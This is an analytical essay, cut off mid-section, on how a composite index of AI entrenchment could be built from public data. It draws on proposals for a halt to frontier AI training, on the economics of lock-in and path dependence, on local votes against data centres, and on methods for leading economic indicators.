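# Designing a composite index of AI entrenchment from public data

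## Why someone would want an index of AI entrenchment

An index of AI entrenchment would be a single number that tracks how costly and politically difficult it has become to halt the development of frontier AI. It would combine public figures on investment, contracts, revenue and use. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the newest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the work of building their successors.

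The idea of a halt reached the US Congress in 2026. In March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a moratorium on building data centres, which frontier AI depends on for computing (Anton Leicht, *Press Play To Continue*). In September *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported a further bill to permanently ban AI that far exceeds human ability. Company leaders have since asked for limits too. According to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed on 30 November that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and that the government be able to block training. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, fearing it would give China an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence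 is developing too fast*, Associated Press).

People mostly assert, rather than demonstrate, whether AI's advance can still be halted and for how much longer. The Australian Institute of International Affairs commentary *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* opens by claiming that the world "may have lost the power to stop AI's advance". An index would give readers some way to check such claims.

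### What a halt would stop

Developers make a model in a long computation called training, then run the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which is called inference. According to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), training a frontier model takes 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, while a cluster of only a few can run it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours stopping the race to superintelligence.

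A halt is an enforced stop to training models more capable than existing ones, which would stay in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by colleagues of Barnett, would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps used to measure computing work. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly $500,000 of hardware in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict some research, because better algorithms yield more capable models from the same amount of computing.

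Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both exceed that ceiling, so the draft would forbid repeating training runs that companies have already completed. This makes it somewhat stricter than a simple halt, though people could go on using both models.

Withdrawal, which means taking deployed models out of use, is a larger step than a halt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that once finance, logistics, medicine or communications rely on a process that runs through AI, an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to switch it off but no workable alternative. Fallback systems and retained human expertise make withdrawal easier, if somebody has paid to maintain them. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in a position paper on "AI Lock-In", add that heavy reliance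 erodes the skills people would need when the systems become unavailable. Little of this applies directly to a halt. A hospital that reads scans with a 2026 model would keep that model and go without the 2027 one, while people who had lent money on the expectation of the 2027 model would lose more than the hospital.

Figures on how many firms use AI every day are among the easiest to find for an index, but they indicate the cost of a withdrawal much better than the cost of a halt.

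A halt may also have to include part of a withdrawal. Barnett notes that if rival states do not trust their instruments to distinguish training from inference, their last resort is to power the chips down and let each other's inspectors confirm it, which also ends the economic benefit of existing models. And if the halt comes after a developer has trained a model that is dangerous in itself, stopping further training is not enough. Governments would then have to control who runs the model, on hardware that is far harder to track.

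A ban on releasing new models while companies keep developing them internally is neither of these things, though newspapers may well call it a pause.

### The case that delay makes a halt harder

The argument is that every year of waiting adds people and institutions with something to lose from a pause. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, addresses those who would wait until AI can do most jobs as well as skilled humans. Dickens argues that by then the technology will be so valuable that the temptation to continue will be intense and industry lobbyists will fight hard. AI will also help small groups do AI research that once took a team of PhDs, so an enforcer would have to search more places, and smaller ones. Barnett argues that the most visible downsides of restraint grow as the economy, the military and daily life absorb AI, and that large investments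 already assume capabilities will keep improving. Scher and colleagues worry more about enforcement, because they expect chips to spread and the supply chain to become less concentrated the longer an agreement is delayed.

*We need a hardware moratorium now*, a campaigner's post from February 2026, makes the bluntest version of the argument. It attributes 20% to 40% of US economic growth in 2025 to AI investment and concludes that stopping now would cause a severe but survivable correction, probably including a recession, whereas deeper dependence leads toward "a point where halting becomes impossible regardless of the danger". That last step is weak because the growth estimate is so imprecise and doesn't explain why a large enough recession would make a halt impossible rather than very unpleasant. In 2020, governments accepted severe economic harm when they closed much of their economies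 to slow a virus.

### The case that a later halt may be easier

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, gave the opposing view on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. Shulman expects "much greater" political momentum once there is clear evidence that AI has reached spectacular capabilities. Extra months would also be most valuable then, because AI would be speeding up its own development. An early pause, especially a voluntary one, might use up the willingness to pause again at that stage. Shulman sees a stronger case for binding international controls closer to that time, so the disagreement with Dickens is largely about timing.

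Public opinion gives this view some support. Ortutay and Sanders report a poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), the pollster's own account, reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. However, a single poll measures opinion at one point in time, while Shulman's claim is about a change. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

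Dickens concedes much of the point. If AI starts taking jobs, the anger might outweigh the economic incentive to continue, and Dickens hopes it will. Katja Grace, another advocate of an early pause, is less willing to wait for that. In *AI pause: the case for ASAP*, Grace argues that nobody can stop instantly, and that a first pause would make a second one easier because a major obstacle now is the belief that pausing is impossible. In the replies to the essay, one reader thinks Washington could get about 80% of the effect of a proper pause by telling the big American labs to stop and settling the details later. Another is close to 50–50 on whether an early pause raises or lowers the chance of a later one, since a pause that looked needless, or that let China catch up, could discredit the idea.

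Some of the difficulty of pausing AI doesn't depend on when a pause is attempted or how much companies are spending at the time. Leicht opposes a pause at any time, mainly because a national one would push chips, capital and talent abroad, but grants that shutting down the AI supply chain would be "costly, but not strictly speaking impossible". *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training at a *New York Times* panel in November, fellow panellist Max Hodak objected that a ban would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (CNA, 2026) cites an expert who thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

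The cost of a halt is rising, and the will to impose one may be rising too. Dickens and Shulman disagree about which will rise faster, and neither offers a time series. An index could provide one for the cost, as long as its designer tracks public concern separately. If both went into the same total, a rise in one would offset a rise in the other, and the total could stay flat while both were rising.

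### What a composite index is

A composite index is a single number computed from several measured series, called indicators, by a stated rule. The best-known example is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990 to compare countries on more than income. It combines life expectancy, years of schooling and national income per person. Because these indicators have different units, each is first converted to a scale from 0 to 1. For life expectancy the scale runs from 20 years to 85, so a country with a life expectancy of 72 scores (72 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.8. If the same country scores 0.6 on schooling and 0.7 on income, its index is the cube root of the product of the three scores, about 0.695.

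Each step involves a choice, such as which indicators to use, where each scale begins and ends, and how much a high income can offset poor schooling. The result is easy to compare across countries and years, but it hides a lot.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), another composite index, scores countries on their rules and programmes for responsible AI. According to its methodology, the scores reduce complex institutional and legal realities to summary measures, and they record whether the rules and programmes exist without directly assessing whether they work. An entrenchment index would face a similar gap. Company accounts show data-centre spending but not how difficult a halt would be, so the designer has to argue that spending can stand in for that difficulty.

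### Who would use it

A government that does not want a halt today but might want one later needs to know how much harder a halt would become after another year of waiting, so the slope of the index matters more to it than the level. It also needs warning well in advance. One reply to Grace's essay suggests that a pause would probably follow years of building support and drafting proposals, a failed round of negotiations and then a successful one, with a start date two years after that. If that is roughly right, a government deciding in 2027 has to consider entrenchment in around 2030, and would look for leading indicators such as signed contracts for unbuilt computing capacity. It would want the components as well as the total, because a score that is high because banks have lent heavily against data centres calls for different preparations from one that is high because ministries cannot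 process claims without a model.

A government should probably not want an index that triggers its decisions automatically. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns against treating indicators of AI progress as "trip wires", because AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were meant to last for years. According to the report, the value of such indicators lies in steady assessment and a shared vocabulary.

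A campaigner needs something simpler, a single number that a journalist can put in a headline, preferably higher than last year's, and so may be tempted to pick the fastest-growing indicators. But the number could also help the other side. One reply to Grace calls a pause a "fairy tale" because capital will decide the matter, and its writer could cite a steadily rising index as evidence. If Grace is right that a sense of impossibility holds people back, a campaigner needs an index that can show that a halt is still feasible as well as that it is getting harder.

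The researcher wants to find out whether the window is closing at all, which requires an index that can fall. An index built only from cumulative investment can't fall, so it would confirm Dickens's view whatever happened. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows the kind of quantity a researcher might prefer. It models a pause agreement between the United States and China, in which each side needs enough warning time to react if the other secretly resumes. As computing power grows, the country that is behind could catch up faster, so the warning time shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years in. Once it drops below 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than both countries will pay. These exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody should plan around them. But the model's structure is useful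 because it specifies a variable, explains why a particular value of it matters, and could turn out wrong. A company's capital spending may track warning time only loosely.

### Whether such an index exists

A web search and a search of the preprint literature in December 2026 found no published index of how hard it has become to halt frontier AI, though the searches may have missed one. They did find some related work. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a composite measure of how power is distributed among the groups that build, use and live with AI. That is relevant to who could resist a halt, but it doesn't measure what a halt would cost. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is closer to an entrenchment index. Its "Tragedy Index" grades five conditions for coordination failure from 1 (low) to 4 (extreme), averages the grades and raises ten to that power. The paper applies the index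 to AI governance, among other fields, and states that the scores are not measured probabilities or durations. The grades are the author's assessments, whereas an entrenchment index could be built from filings and surveys.

Whether the index is worth building depends on two questions. The first is whether anyone can measure entrenchment from public data, since those data record spending, sales and use, while entrenchment depends on what would be lost in a halt and who would block it. The second is whether any value of the index could credibly mark a point of no return, after which no one who wanted a halt could achieve it. Barnett, who believes the window for a halt is closing, doubts that anyone can currently identify such a point in advance, and therefore advises governments to act early.

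## What entrenchment is and what it is not

Entrenchment is the loss that a halt would impose at a given date, relative to how much of it the people deciding are able and willing to bear. The loss is the difference between a future in which developers go on training better models and one in which they cannot, with today's models still running in both. It includes the fall in value of half-built data centres, the wages of the people building them and the payments due on computing capacity that nobody would need. It does not include the dangers that a halt would avert, because those are the reason for having one. Fear of those dangers still affects entrenchment, because it makes people willing to bear more of the loss.

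Suppose, using invented figures, that a halt this year would cost $600 billion and that Congress would tolerate a cost of $1 trillion. The ratio of cost to tolerance is 0.6. A year later the cost has risen to $900 billion, but an accident involving AI has frightened legislators into tolerating $2 trillion, so the ratio has fallen to 0.45. A halt is now easier to get even though it would cost 50% more. Nobody publishes a real figure for tolerance, so an index can't report the ratio and has to keep cost and tolerance separate.

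Entrenchment also depends on who orders the halt. If Congress acted alone, the loss would include any ground American companies gave up to Chinese ones. A joint agreement with China would avoid most of that loss but add the cost of inspections. The designer has to pick one kind of halt and one decision-maker and use them every year.

### Three hard cases

An AI industry could have revenue of several hundred billion dollars a year and still be barely entrenched if it had no debt, paid for its data centres out of sales, and served customers who were content with what they had. A halt would cancel next year's building work and not much else. A smaller industry that had borrowed heavily on the promise of its next model would score higher on the index.

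A single model might match donated organs to patients across a country where the staff who once did the matching by hand have retired. It would bring in almost no revenue, but people would die if it were withdrawn. A halt to developing new models, however, would leave it running. Other services need regular successors to their models. A small company that protects water utilities from AI-run break-ins needs models about as good as the attackers' models, so a halt that attackers could evade would soon make its product useless. For each use of AI, a designer of the index should ask how quickly that use would lose its value without a newer model.

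The third case is a halt that leaves every existing model and all of its revenue in place. Such a halt can still lower a company's value by ending its expected growth. For example, a company that earns $10 billion a year in profit, and whose investors want a 10% return, is worth 10 / 0.10 = $100 billion if they expect flat profits. If they expect profits to grow by 6% a year forever, it is worth 10 / (0.10 − 0.06) = $250 billion. A halt that ended the growth would reduce the company's value by $150 billion, even if it kept all its customers.

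The real loss could be smaller or larger than that. Developers would stop paying for training runs, which would raise their profits. But rivals would catch up with a frontier that no longer moved, which would push prices down. Either way, current revenue is a poor guide to the cost of a halt, and the amount investors have paid for growth is a better one.

### Capability, concentration and decisive economic advantage

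More capable models can increase or reduce entrenchment. If today's models already do most of what customers want, customers lose less by forgoing the next one. But a big jump in capability may convince investors and generals that the next jump will be worth even more. Market concentration can also have either effect. A regulator can supervise three developers more easily than thirty, but three developers can also agree more easily on a lobbying campaign.

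Decisive economic advantage, a concept from the American policy research organisation RAND, sounds closer to entrenchment than it is. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, during the arrival of AI that can do any work a human can. The model tracks the gaps between their AI quality, how widely they use AI, and their hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use yields experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when these feedbacks widen the gap so much that nothing the follower can feasibly do will close it in time to matter. Sytsma labels the most severe cases DEA-100, meaning that the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within the simulated period.

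Decisive advantage is a relation between two competitors, whereas entrenchment is a relation between an activity and the people who might stop it. Two evenly matched blocs have no decisive advantage over each other, yet each might find a halt intolerable because it doesn't trust the other to comply. A bloc with a very large lead, however, might be able to stop for a year at little risk.

Sytsma also finds that the follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. This resembles the argument that delay makes a halt harder, but it isn't evidence for it, because the interventions in the model are attempts to catch up and the model leaves out misuse and loss of control, the main reasons to want a halt. Sytsma's advice to monitor the strength of the feedbacks, rather than wait for AI to reach particular milestones, is more applicable here.

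### How a choice becomes hard to reverse

Economists have studied such feedbacks since the 1980s as path dependence, meaning that the outcome of a process depends on the order of earlier, perhaps trivial, events. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, recounts that there were no more than about 5,000 American typewriters with this layout at the start of the 1880s, when rival designs were multiplying. By the mid-1890s it was becoming the industry standard, although better engineering had removed the original reason for it, to stop the type bars from jamming.

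David gives three reasons why QWERTY became locked in. The first, technical interrelatedness, is that typists' skills had to match the keyboard layout. The second, economies of scale, is that each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful, and the reverse, so the cost of the whole system fell as it spread. The third, quasi-irreversibility of investment, is that retraining typists was expensive. Manufacturers could change their keyboards at little cost, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

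Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, turned this kind of story into a model, which became widely known through a journal article of 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete for a long line of adopters. Half the adopters are of type R and naturally prefer A, and half are of type S and naturally prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each picks whichever technology pays more at that moment. The payoff rises with the number of people who have already chosen the technology. With some illustrative numbers:

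| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of A | 6 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of B |
| Type S | 7 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of A | 9 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of B |

At first each type follows its own taste, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one at random, as if by coin toss. But type S initially values B only 2 more than A, and each adopter in A's lead reduces that gap by 0.5. Once A leads by more than 4, type S chooses A as well. Everyone then chooses A, so its lead keeps growing and the market is locked in. If B gets ahead by more than 8 first, type R switches to B and everyone chooses B from then on. With these numbers A wins about two times in three, and nobody can tell beforehand which will win. If payoffs fell with adoption instead, the two technologies would end up sharing the market, and early chance events would not affect the long-run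 outcome.

Just after lock-in, a small subsidy to B would still win back type S. When A leads by 20, the subsidy has to exceed 8, and when A leads by 100, it has to exceed 48. Arthur concludes that marginal taxes and subsidies stop working after lock-in, although a large enough push still works. Entrenchment is similarly the size of the push needed at a given date.

Adopters in Arthur's model choose between two technologies, whereas a halt stops one technology at its current version, so the model doesn't describe a halt. Arthur also assumes that the version each adopter gets stays fixed. If the process stopped, past adopters would lose nothing, and the whole loss would fall on people who had not yet adopted. That supports measuring the loss from a halt by expected future gains rather than by existing use.

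Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, extended the idea from single products to whole systems. Unruh argues that technologies which save both carbon and money spread slowly because power stations, cars, roads, regulators, suppliers and subsidies developed together and support one another. Unruh calls this system a techno-institutional complex. Besides economies of scale, learning and networks, Unruh lists adaptive expectations, which means that people become more confident a technology will last as more of them adopt it. Unruh stresses that carbon lock-in is persistent but not permanent.

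Seto, Davis and colleagues write in *Carbon Lock-In* that energy is especially prone to entrenchment because its infrastructure is expensive and long-lasting. AI infrastructure is also expensive, but it doesn't last as long. A coal plant can run for decades, whereas AI chips become outdated within several years. If companies stopped replacing the chips, part of the entrenchment would fade on its own.

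### The objection that lock-in is only the better choice persisting

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that most alleged lock-in is harmless. They separate three claims that are often confused. An early choice may simply have lasting effects. It may turn out to have been a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. Or it may have been a mistake that people could have avoided, or could profitably correct now, but did not. Only the third is a market failure, and they think it is rare, because anyone who sees that people are stuck with the worse option can make money by moving them to the better one. For example, the owner of a better technology can subsidise its first users and recover the money from later ones.

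Their main case is the contest between the videotape formats Betamax and VHS. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Despite that lead, VHS launched there in 1977 and was outselling Betamax within months. VHS used a larger cassette that could record for longer, and buyers wanted to record whole films and football matches.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that this defines the problem away. If lock-in means only a situation that everyone would gain by leaving, even after paying all the costs of leaving, it will be rare because sensible people would already have left. David instead uses "lock-in" to mean a system's entry into a state that it cannot leave without an outside shock. Such a state can be good, bad or neither. Leaving a bad one may be expensive because nobody wants to move first,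 and some of that expense might have been avoidable earlier. A government might be able to organise the move even where private bargaining can't.

The critics have the stronger position on the historical facts. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay) finds that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs, and *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) calls QWERTY's supposed inefficiency a misconception. Railways are a more mixed case. *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010) describes a history of track gauges by Doug Puffert that falls between the two camps.

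David's definition is more useful for an index because it doesn't require showing that frontier AI was a bad choice. A halt may be costly because better models would be very valuable, or because companies and governments have committed to a course they now regret. Under it, both count as entrenchment, so people who disagree about AI could still agree on the index's value.

The difference affects what a government should do, because a government can do something about a race that each developer would leave if the others did, but it can't negotiate away the value of a cure that the next model might have found. When company leaders ask for limits that bind all of them, as some did in November 2026, they are at least claiming to be in such a race.

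### The causes of entrenchment

Sunk capital is money already spent, and it is gone whether or not a halt comes. The loss from a halt is the difference between what a data centre would earn with newer models and what it can earn without them. A building full of chips keeps part of its value because it can still run existing models, though a site suited only to training might keep very little.

**Contracts.** Companies also commit to buying chips, power and computing capacity that do not exist yet. How much a halt would cost them depends on the cancellation terms and on whether the law imposing the halt would excuse them from paying. Two contracts of the same size can therefore add very different amounts to entrenchment.

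**Learning and network effects.** Teams that train frontier models learn things they never write down, and during a long halt they would scatter and forget them. Network effects, such as the software that other companies build around a popular model, matter less because the model would still be there. They mostly make the model harder to withdraw.

**Lost human skills** are also mainly a withdrawal problem. They matter for a halt only when people have given them up in anticipation of better AI. Suppose that law firms stop hiring trainees in 2027 because they expect the models of 2030 to do a senior lawyer's work. A halt in 2028 would leave them without those models and, a few years later, without senior lawyers.

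**Exposed savings and credit.** When pension funds hold AI shares, and banks and insurers lend against data centres, a halt hurts people who never chose to invest in AI. This cause affects both parts of the definition, since it enlarges the loss and reduces a government's ability to bear it. The government may have to rescue lenders while its tax revenue is falling.

**Organised beneficiaries.** Lobbying does not change the loss a halt would cause, but it makes politicians less willing to impose one. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that two networks of political action committees, groups that raise and spend money on elections, put $50.7 million into the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate for Congress in New York. But the networks were on different sides. OpenAI's president helped to fund Leading the Future, while Public First, whose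 donors include Anthropic's chief executive, favours tighter regulation. An indicator of total "AI industry political spending" would count both networks' spending as resistance to a halt.

**Military reliance.** If a country stopped training AI, its armed forces would keep the systems they have. They would lose by falling behind a rival that kept training, so the loss depends heavily on whether the rival also stops and whether anyone can verify that it has. This may be the largest loss for a government acting alone. It is probably also the hardest to find in public data, since armed forces don't publish how much they depend on a system.

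### Growth can also breed resistance

Entrenchment may not simply rise as an industry grows, although the lock-in literature might suggest that it does. American votes on data centres on 3 November 2026 give a reason to doubt it. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures in 10 states, while Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) puts the number of states at 13. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) reports that all but one of the measures went against data centres. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

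Ohio, which has more than 200 data centres, held 21 of the votes. Several towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others banned them outright. A co-founder of Conserve Ohio, a group that campaigns against very large data centres, told Ruddock that at least five places had passed measures with more than 70% of the vote.

Local opposition was already costing developers money. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. Its second-quarter count was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion, but that may not be the same measure, so the three figures don't make a reliable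 trend.

None of these votes called for a halt. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger about utility costs and pollution. If one town rejects a developer, the developer can try another, and no local measure stops anyone from training a model. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the results overstate hostility nationwide. A state-wide poll is a better guide to general opinion, and Trapnell cites one in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

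Still, the votes make the number of data centres hard to use in an index. Each new data centre puts more capital at stake, which makes a halt costlier, but it also creates neighbours who would welcome a halt, or at least not fight it. A higher count could therefore indicate either more entrenchment or less.

Political spending has the same defect, because a rise could mean that the industry is powerful or that it is worried. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election, which observers of the industry read as a retreat from an angry public. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans the groups backed lost.

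Construction can still count towards the loss, but polls, ballot results and blocked projects belong in the separate record of public concern. Political spending should probably stay out of both until someone can show what effect it has.

### A measure built from causes

Whether an index is valid depends on whether the thing measured causes its indicators or the indicators cause it. When a patient has a fever, thermometers in the mouth, ear and armpit all read high because one hidden condition raises all three readings. Statisticians call this a reflective measure. Each indicator is xᵢ = λᵢη + eᵢ, where η is the hidden condition, λᵢ is how strongly the indicator responds to it and eᵢ is error.

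In a formative measure, by contrast, the indicators determine the construct. The usual example is socioeconomic status, which people build from income, education and occupation. Losing a job lowers someone's status, but the lower status did not cause the job loss. The construct η is a weighted sum of the indicators, η = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, or combines them by some other rule. Entrenchment is formative. It rises because a company signs a contract or a pension fund buys shares.

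This rules out the most familiar check on an index, which is whether its indicators move together. Researchers often measure that with Cronbach's alpha, which gets close to 1 when the items on a questionnaire agree. But bank lending and military reliance needn't move together, and a designer who dropped one for failing to match the other would lose a cause of entrenchment. Agreement wouldn't prove much either, since nearly every data series about AI rises in a boom.

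Leaving out an indicator does more harm than it would in a reflective measure. If one of three thermometers is removed, the other two still measure temperature, but an index that leaves out credit measures something narrower than entrenchment. The designer therefore has to defend the list of causes. The designer also can't derive the weights from correlations among the indicators, and needs outside evidence about how much each cause matters.

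Entrenchment can feed back into its own causes. If investors decide that no government will dare to stop AI, they will lend more freely. Unruh describes a similar loop between energy companies and the institutions that grow up around them. A designer can deal with this by assuming that this year's indicators determine this year's entrenchment, which may then influence next year's indicators.

The remaining step is to check the index against effects that entrenchment ought to have, possibly using share prices. Suppose that a bill in Congress raises the chance of a halt by one percentage point and AI companies lose $30 billion in value that day. The drop implies that investors expect a halt to cost those companies about $3 trillion ($30 billion / 0.01). If the index rises over several years, this implied loss should rise as well. The weakness of this check is that somebody has to estimate the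 change in the chance of a halt, perhaps from a prediction market.

State politics could provide another check on the index. According to Data Center Watch, Maine came within one House vote of the first state-wide ban on data centres. Ruddock reports that the governors-elect of Maine and Georgia, a centre of new construction, have both called for a pause in building them. A designer could estimate how much each state would lose from a construction ban before its legislature votes, and then see whether states with more to lose are less likely to pass one. If Georgia acts as readily as Maine, either the index has measured the loss badly or resistance matters more than the loss does.

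## Leading and lagging signals, and how to join them

A company may sign a contract for computing capacity in 2026, pay for it in 2027, switch it on in 2028 and still be looking for customers in 2029. An index that adds this year's contracts to this year's revenue therefore mixes plans for the end of the decade with the results of decisions made years ago. Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1930s, because some parts of an economy turn down before a recession and others only after it begins.

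### What a leading indicator leads

In late 1937 the US Treasury Secretary asked the National Bureau of Economic Research for a list of statistics that would signal turns in the business cycle. Mitchell and Burns (1938), in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, first had to decide when past recoveries had begun. They took tentative dates from trade and financial journals, found the month in which each statistical series had turned, and then moved the tentative dates towards the months where those turns clustered. They called the adjusted dates reference dates. A series leads if it usually turns before the reference date, coincides if it turns at about the same time, and lags if it turns later.

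Mitchell and Burns examined 487 American series and kept 71 that had behaved fairly consistently at recoveries. They wrote that an ideal indicator would cover at least half a century, move smoothly and always lead by the same interval, but they found none that did. Pig-iron production, for instance, turned up an average of three months before the reference date between 1879 and 1933, but the timing ranged from thirteen months before it to one month after. They advised people to watch many series at once, and called their list a "registering device" rather than a forecasting machine.

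Stock and Watson (1989), in *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators*, asked what such indicators are supposed to lead. Output alone won't do, because a drought can cut farm output while the rest of the economy carries on as normal. They assumed instead that a single hidden variable, the state of the economy, moves several series together. In simplified form:

ΔXᵢ(t) = βᵢ + γᵢΔC(t) + uᵢ(t)

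Here ΔXᵢ(t) is the growth of series i in month t, and βᵢ is its average drift. ΔC(t) is the change in the hidden state, γᵢ is how strongly the series responds to it, and uᵢ(t) is whatever affects that series alone. They estimated C from industrial production, personal income, sales and hours worked. They defined "leading" exactly, by making their leading index a forecast of how much C will grow over the next six months.

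This model suits a recession better than entrenchment because it treats the hidden state as the cause of the series, whereas contracts and loans cause entrenchment. Applied to AI data, it would probably produce a good measure of the investment boom rather than of entrenchment. A close fit would not prove much either. Stock and Watson warn that the model has no empirical content when it is fitted to three series if each one's movements are unrelated from one month to the next, because a single hidden factor can always account for them.

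### A false alarm

The best-known descendant of the 1937 list is the Leading Economic Index. It combines ten series, including factory orders, building permits, share prices and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The Conference Board (2022), the business research organisation that publishes it, estimates that the index leads turning points in the economy by around seven months.

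In July 2022 the Board announced that the leading index had fallen for a fourth month in a row and that a US recession around the end of the year was "now likely". The recession didn't come, and the Board's coincident index, which tracks current activity, was rising at the time of the warning and still rising in January 2024. The following month the Conference Board (2024) withdrew the recession signal because six of the leading index's ten components had improved over the previous six months.

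The Board's rule of thumb for a recession signal requires the index to fall by more than 4.4% in six months while most of its components weaken. In the first half of 2022 it had fallen by only 1.8%, so the first warning did not meet this rule. Even a decline across most components can be weaker evidence than it appears, because several may fall for the same reason. Share prices, building permits and the interest-rate gap all respond when a central bank raises rates quickly, as the Federal Reserve did in 2022, so much of their joint decline may have had one cause. Four of the ten components also describe manufacturing, although most Americans work in services.

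An entrenchment index would be open to the same mistake, since most AI series rise together in a boom. Its designer would also have far less history to learn from. Economists could see that the 2022 warning was wrong because they know what a recession looks like, whereas a false alarm about entrenchment might go unnoticed.

### Entrenchment has no reference date

Recessions make good reference events because there have been many of them and economists can agree, to within a few months, on when each one began. No government has yet tried to halt frontier AI, so we can't measure how long before a failed halt contracts start to rise. Calling contracts a leading signal therefore depends on an argument about causes rather than a track record.

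Part of the business-cycle method still works without such an event. Mitchell and Burns point out that an error in a reference date changes the length of each lead but not the order in which the series turn. A designer could therefore establish that contracts usually turn before capital spending, and capital spending before revenue, without dating entrenchment. But this requires turning points, and AI investment and revenue have mostly risen.

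The label "leading" also fits contracts only partly. A contract that the buyer can't cancel raises the cost of a halt as soon as it is signed, so it is a coincident signal of that part of the loss. It is a leading signal only of what follows from it, such as loans, jobs and customers. "Committed" and "realised" are safer labels because anyone can check them against a company's filings without first deciding when entrenchment occurs.

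### From commitment to reliance

The case for watching contracts assumes that a company that signs for future capacity will pay for it and get it working. It also assumes that customers will then pay to use that capacity, build it into their daily work, and eventually find the work hard to do without it. The lags below are rough assumptions that a designer would have to replace with estimates.

| Step | Assumed lag | What can break it |
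|---|---|---|
| Commitment to spending | 6 months to 3 years | The buyer cancels, renegotiates or can't borrow |
| Spending to working capacity | 6 months to 2 years | Parts or a grid connection arrive late, or a town rejects the site |
| Working capacity to revenue | Up to 1 year | Prices fall, or the capacity stands idle |
| Revenue to integration | 1 to 3 years | Customers try the product and drop it |
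| Integration to reliance | 2 to 10 years | Customers keep trained staff, an older system or a second supplier |

The lags add up to between 4 and 19 years, a range too wide to be much use for forecasting. Commitments can also drop out along the way. If 80% got through each of the five steps, only about a third of the original commitments (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) would end in reliance.

Rising revenue can also lead companies to sign new contracts, so in some years revenue may rise before contracts do. And some capacity never earns revenue directly because developers use it for training. An index that counted capacity only once it earned revenue would miss this part, even though it is the capacity that would lose its purpose in a halt.

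Integration and reliance, the last two steps, matter least for a halt because they mostly make existing models hard to withdraw. A designer who includes them just to complete the sequence will be measuring the difficulty of withdrawal instead.

### Four ways to join the signals

The simplest method is to put every series on a common scale and average them. Suppose commitments score 90 out of 100 and revenue scores 30, for an average of 60. Some years later, commitments have fallen to 30 and revenue has risen to 90, so the average is still 60. A halt in the earlier year would hit builders and lenders who have yet to see a return, while a halt in the later year would hit an established industry that could keep selling its existing models. A government would have to prepare for them differently, but the index has the same value in both years. Changing the weights wouldn't fix this, because other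 pairs of dissimilar cases would then get the same value.

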